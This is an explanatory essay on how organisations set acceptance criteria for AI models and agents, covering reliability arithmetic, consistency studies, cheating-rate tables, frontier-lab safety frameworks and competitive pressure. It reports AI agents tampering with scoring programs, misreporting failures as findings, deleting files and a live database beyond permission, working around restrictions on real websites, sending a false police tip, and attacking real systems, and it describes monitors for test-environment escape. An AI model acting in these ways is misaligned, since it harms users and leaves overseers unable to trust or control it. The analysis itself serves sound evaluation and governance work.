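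A model can average 82% and still fail every task, because passing a task means meeting all of its requirements. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only about 14% of the time. Some of the failures were also serious. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying, which would have misled anyone who read only its conclusions.

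Whether a model is good enough also depends on the choice of baseline. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor, but not as well as it would expect of an employee.

Epoch decides task by task whether a model is good enough. It dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This level of reliability is enough for charts because a bad one is easy to spot and quick to redo, but it would be too low for payroll.

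Epoch's results come from a few tasks at one small organisation, so an accountancy firm shouldn't choose a model based on them, but it should copy the method. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the newest models are still uneven, and that their weaknesses are harder to describe now that they are no longer mostly simple errors. If nobody can describe those weaknesses in general terms, the firm has to look for them in its own work.

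NIST, the US standards agency, found that agents sometimes solve benchmark tasks with information that wouldn't be available in the situation the test imitates. Private tasks, drawn from a firm's own unpublished cases, also make this harder, as long as the model can't access the answers.

### Long tasks and repeated runs

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. It has many chances to go wrong in a long task. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance that it gets all 100 steps of a task right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

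| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real agents can do better than the table, because they notice some of their mistakes. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its errors does as well as one that gets 99.9% right. Errors also tend to cluster in difficult tasks, so more of the other tasks are free of errors. A deployer therefore can't calculate the success rate for whole tasks from the success rate per step. It should set its criterion for the whole task and test the agent on tasks as long as those it will do in use.

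Repeated runs raise a different problem, which an average success rate does not show. Suppose two agents each handle 100 types of customer request and succeed 90% of the time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | always succeeds on 90 types, always fails on 10 | succeeds on every type 9 times in 10 |
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in five runs of a random type | 90% | 99.999% |
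| Five successes in five runs of a random type | 90% | 59% |

Once the company has found the ten types of request that agent A handles badly, it can use the agent safely by sending those requests to staff. No type of request is safe to leave to agent B without checks. Agent B looks nearly perfect when developers report whether a model solved a task at least once in several attempts, but customers get only one attempt.

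Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this kind of difference in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 research and file-handling tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, and ran each one five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail a fifth of the time. From the results they calculated four things:

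- consistency, or whether the agent does the same thing on each run
- robustness, or whether it copes with rewording and faults
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

The score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², averaged over the tasks, where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. An agent scores 1 on a task if all five runs succeed or all five fail, but only 0.36 if four of the five succeed.

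Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the research tasks. The agents handled broken tools well, but some did worse when the researchers reworded the same request. Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation in customer service was a wrong charge or refund. Newer models also gave better estimates of their own success rates, but their consistency remained low.

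Consistency is only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe all their measures as independent of it. An agent with an average success rate of 99% must score at least 0.96 for consistency because it fails so rarely, while one with a rate of 80% could score anywhere from 0.36 to 1. High enough accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency, but at the levels many deployers see today, both are worth measuring. The study also covers only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, and predates the models that Epoch tested in November.

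The researchers recommend that an organisation require minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a pilot to real work, with stricter minimums for agents that act more independently. A coding assistant that is right 90% of the time can be useful to a programmer who reviews its suggestions, but the same rate may be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds unsupervised. They also leave safety out of their overall score, because a rare catastrophe could go unnoticed in a good average.

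### Cheating rates and permissions

An agent can also appear to succeed by cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, or crossing a boundary to finish the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

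| Model | Cheating rate | Runs with cheating, out of 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 41 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 509 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628 |

The last column assumes that the company's tasks offer as many chances to cheat as Gray Swan's. If only one in 20 of its tasks offers a chance to cheat, and the agents never cheat on the others, the range is from about one case every two or three days to 31 a day. The rates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same 4.1% rate as Fable 5.2, but with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, or 12 to 78 cases in 1,000 runs. Automated monitors can miss cases too, so UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the cheating rates from its own tests as lower bounds.

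The harm an agent does depends on how much damage each case of cheating causes, as well as on how often it cheats. Suppose Gemini 3.8 Flash works on copies of files, so that each case wastes five minutes of somebody's time. Its 628 cases a day would waste about 52 hours. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra can delete other teams' files, and each case makes a team lose ten hours. Its eight cases a day would waste 80 hours, so it would do more harm even though it cheats far less often.

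Permissions are also easier to verify than behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues mention that an AI assistant from Replit, a software company, deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. An instruction makes an action less likely, but somebody has to measure by how much. If the agent's account lacks the right to delete the database, the agent cannot delete it through that account unless it finds a security flaw.

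An acceptance criterion for an agent should list what the agent may read, change, send and spend, as well as the success rate it must reach. Having a person approve every action would take too long, but approving only the few that can't be undone may not. If one run in 50 includes such an action and checking it properly takes a minute, 1,000 runs a day need 20 minutes of checking.

### When tests reach real websites

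Developers face the same problem when they test agents. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

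Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that, in earlier hacking tests, several models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's engineers later altered the record of one of these tests to make it clearer to the model that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

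Anthropic argued that this behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for attacks, but the October report also covered internal use, so even deployers whose work has nothing to do with hacking shouldn't assume that an agent will respect more ordinary restrictions.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for agents that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In October the company also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension limits the damage models can do, even if no one knows how often they misbehave. But it makes the tests less realistic, since a model may act differently on a saved copy of a website. Developers will therefore need other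 evidence about how their agents behave online.

### Severe risks: how capable, or how dangerous?

Permissions can't stop a customer from using the model to help attack a power grid. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) commit to writing "systemic risk acceptance criteria" for risks of this kind. They can use the code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI.

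For each of these, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier beyond the model's present abilities. For cyberattacks, for instance, a low tier might cover models that find known flaws in small programs, and a high tier might cover models that break into well-defended systems without expert help. The developer must then explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

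The code also requires a safety margin, because tests can underestimate what a model can do. Suppose a tier begins when a model solves 50% of a set of hacking problems, and a new model solves 40%. If better instructions and tools have added 15 points to earlier models' scores after release, the developer should treat the new model as already in the tier. Anthropic similarly released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections before determining whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

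These tiers are mostly capability thresholds. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts them with risk thresholds, which directly limit the probability of a given level of harm. For example, a model might be allowed to raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack over a certain size by no more than a set amount.

A capability threshold can be derived from a risk threshold, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose society will accept at most one extra terrorist attack per century because of a model (the risk threshold), and an estimated 50 people a year would try to use it for one. The model may then raise each person's chance of success by at most 1 in 5,000. If safeguards block an estimated 95% of the help, the model without safeguards could raise it by up to 1 in 250, which is the capability threshold.

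Both estimates are weak. If 500 people tried instead of 50, the limit would be ten times stricter. Testing is also hard, since ruling out a success rate of 1 in 250 would take about 750 volunteers attempting a harmless substitute task, all of them failing. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately define the acceptable risk.

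This is good advice, because a capability threshold has no clear justification unless it is tied to a stated risk. Nobody can say whether "substantial help to a novice" is too lenient without knowing how many deaths the threshold is meant to prevent. But the code lets signatories choose their own tiers and the size of the margin. An authority that disagrees with their choices has no published figure to cite, as with "appropriate" accuracy.

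### Three company frameworks

The largest American developers had begun writing such rules before the code existed.

| | Anthropic (February 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | capability thresholds, alongside regular reports on overall risk | "High" and "Critical" capability | "critical capability levels" |
| What the company must show | why the remaining risk is acceptable | that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | a reviewed argument that the risk is acceptable |
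| If rivals do less | some measures are only recommendations for the whole industry | may relax its requirements, on stated conditions | adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar rules |

OpenAI comes closest to stating how much harm it has in mind. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A risk threshold also needs a maximum probability, which this definition doesn't give. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, because it could be dangerous before any customer uses it.

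Anthropic has moved furthest towards arguing about overall risk. In a pilot report, it argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the models themselves that contribute to a later catastrophe (Anthropic, 2025). Such a report can cover safeguards and how people actually use a model, which a capability test leaves out. But it is harder for outsiders to check than a test score, because the conclusion depends on how the company weighs many pieces of evidence.

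In all three companies, senior managers make the final decision. They also bear the commercial cost of delay, while the people a catastrophe would harm have no say in the decision.

### May a criterion depend on what competitors do?

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing training or holding back a model if its safeguards weren't good enough for the model's abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped committing to this unilaterally. The new policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks every developer should do. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed it was leading the AI race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

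One reason Anthropic gave was that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do research on the strongest models. It also said that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone, such as security against the best-equipped states.

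Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, thought the change was understandable but worried that without clear trigger points the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Other critics have been harsher. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers cited the February decision.

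The strength of Anthropic's argument depends on the kind of risk. It can be sound for misuse. If a rival already offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, a terrorist refused by Claude will use the rival's, so holding Claude back prevents little harm. Loss of control is different because each company's model is a separate source of danger, and a reckless rival doesn't make an unsafe model at Anthropic any less likely to escape.

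Even if each company reasons correctly, the result can be bad for everyone. Suppose five companies each run an independent 1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, which gives a combined risk of about 4.9%. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would cut the combined risk only to about 3.9%, and all five can use that argument to continue.

A criterion that makes an exception for competitors' behavior can still be a real criterion if the company fixes the exception in advance. Under its framework, OpenAI would relax a requirement because of a rival only after confirming that the situation had really changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and judging that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are much better than an unexplained change of policy, although OpenAI itself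 would decide whether they were met. A company should at least publish the total risk it is accepting, as well as how much it adds to the risk its rivals already pose, so that outsiders can see when the total is rising.

Only a rule that binds every developer removes the excuse that competitors have lower standards. The EU's AI Act is partly such a rule, because its duties for the most capable models also apply to companies that don't sign the code of practice, such as Meta, which refused in 2025. But as long as each company chooses its own acceptance criteria, a less careful one can set a lower standard and put pressure on the rest to follow.
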